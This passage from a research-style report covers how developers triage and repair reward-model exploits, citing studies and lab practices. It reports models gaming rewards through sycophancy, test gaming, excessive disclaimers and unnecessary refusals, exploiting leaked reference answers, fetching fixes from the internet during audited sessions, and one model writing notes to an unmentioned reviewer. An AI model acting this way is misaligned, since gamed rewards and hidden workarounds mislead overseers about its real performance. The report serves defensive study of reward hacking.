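| Redundant spacing | Acceptance | 1.0 | 2% at the optimum, probably never in practice | 2.2 at most | The case reopens at five answers in ten steps |

The stock opening gets a fix despite its low rank because a few lines of code can detect it and the habit could carry over to the next model. Redundant spacing would probably never appear in the run, so five appearances would mean that the estimate of its base rate was wrong or that it had begun to spread.

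### Order and grouping

The developer should correct labels before retraining the reward model, or the new model will learn the old mistakes. The developer should then retrain the reward model before the policy's next training run. *ARES* (2026) follows this order for safety failures, because a policy trained against an unrepaired reward model would keep learning the unsafe behaviour. It also adds examples of general helpfulness and of unnecessary refusals to the repair data to prevent overcorrection. The developer should remove temporary penalties before the final check, since they would hide any remaining bonus.

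Exploits with the same cause can be grouped and treated together. If answers with lists, bold text and long introductions all tended to be more accurate in the preference data, one set of pairs that separates style from accuracy can treat all three. The developer can test the grouping by measuring whether treating one feature also lowers the bonuses for the others. Results from detectors that Beigi and colleagues trained suggest that some exploits have more in common than others. A detector trained on either sycophancy or long answers recognized the other fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. Detectors scored only 0.55 to 0.62 when transferred to or from coding exploits.

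Zarov and colleagues grouped the faults in their environments by mechanism. In 60 environments, some form of the reference answer leaked to the model, most often through feedback, metadata or error messages. Their remedy was to report only correctness, scores and counts. Blocking a single source of leaks was less reliable. In one environment, they removed later versions of the code from the available history, but one audit found that the model then fetched the repository or the fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged 0.58 points, compared with 0.05 for the others. Their advice is to "close the property, not the symptom". For a reward model, that might mean penalizing any fixed opening instead of the word "Okay".

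Retraining once for several exploits also means the developer runs the check only once. The developer should still measure each bonus separately, as the failed citation fix shows. Afterwards, the developer overoptimizes a fresh policy against the new reward model and makes a new catalogue. The gains that Wolf and colleagues measured became small after about three rounds, so the developer should have a specific reason to run a fourth, such as a serious remaining exploit.

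### How laboratories make these choices

Developers have published accounts of parts of this process. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after it began writing notes to a reviewer nobody had mentioned and gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The company changed the environments and resumed from a checkpoint that had not learned these habits. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and reinstated those only after they were fixed. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint with better mathematics, coding and reasoning scores instead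 of the checkpoints that model judges of chat rated highest.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) comes closer to a decision table. It lists six ways in which rewards for coding agents went wrong, divides them into faults the agent exploited and faults in the environment, and gives a defence for each. It includes a separate defence even against downloading the reference solution, which occurred in only 1.9% of cases. Like most of Anthropic's examples, these concern task environments, where what counts as cheating is usually clearer than in a conversation.

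*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a complete loop. For each model-written rubric, an adversary writes a useless answer that should score well, and the same model writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. If the honest answer doesn't outscore the useless one by at least 0.20, the method revises the task and its rubric, keeping a new criterion only if it favours the honest answer. After at most two rounds, it accepts every task, including those the adversary can still exploit, because each is better than before and dropping them would make the training tasks less varied.

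The team sorted 12,147 exploits by type. In about a third, the answer contained wrong content that no criterion penalized, and another third depended on loosely worded criteria. Adding the adversary to a system that already improved its tasks and rubrics raised a medical benchmark score by 2.7 points, which is evidence that finding and repairing exploits helps. But every exploit went through the same repair process, so the experiment can't show whether sorting them by cause or severity helps.

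No published experiment appears to test a whole triage procedure against a simpler policy, such as penalizing every exploit or retraining on all of them at once. Beigi and colleagues compared two fixes, each applied to all of the same exploits. Retraining the reward model left sycophancy at 43.1% and test gaming at 32.3%, while a detector that reduced the reward throughout training left them at 36.4% and 18.4%. They developed the detector themselves, and they didn't test using different fixes for different exploits.
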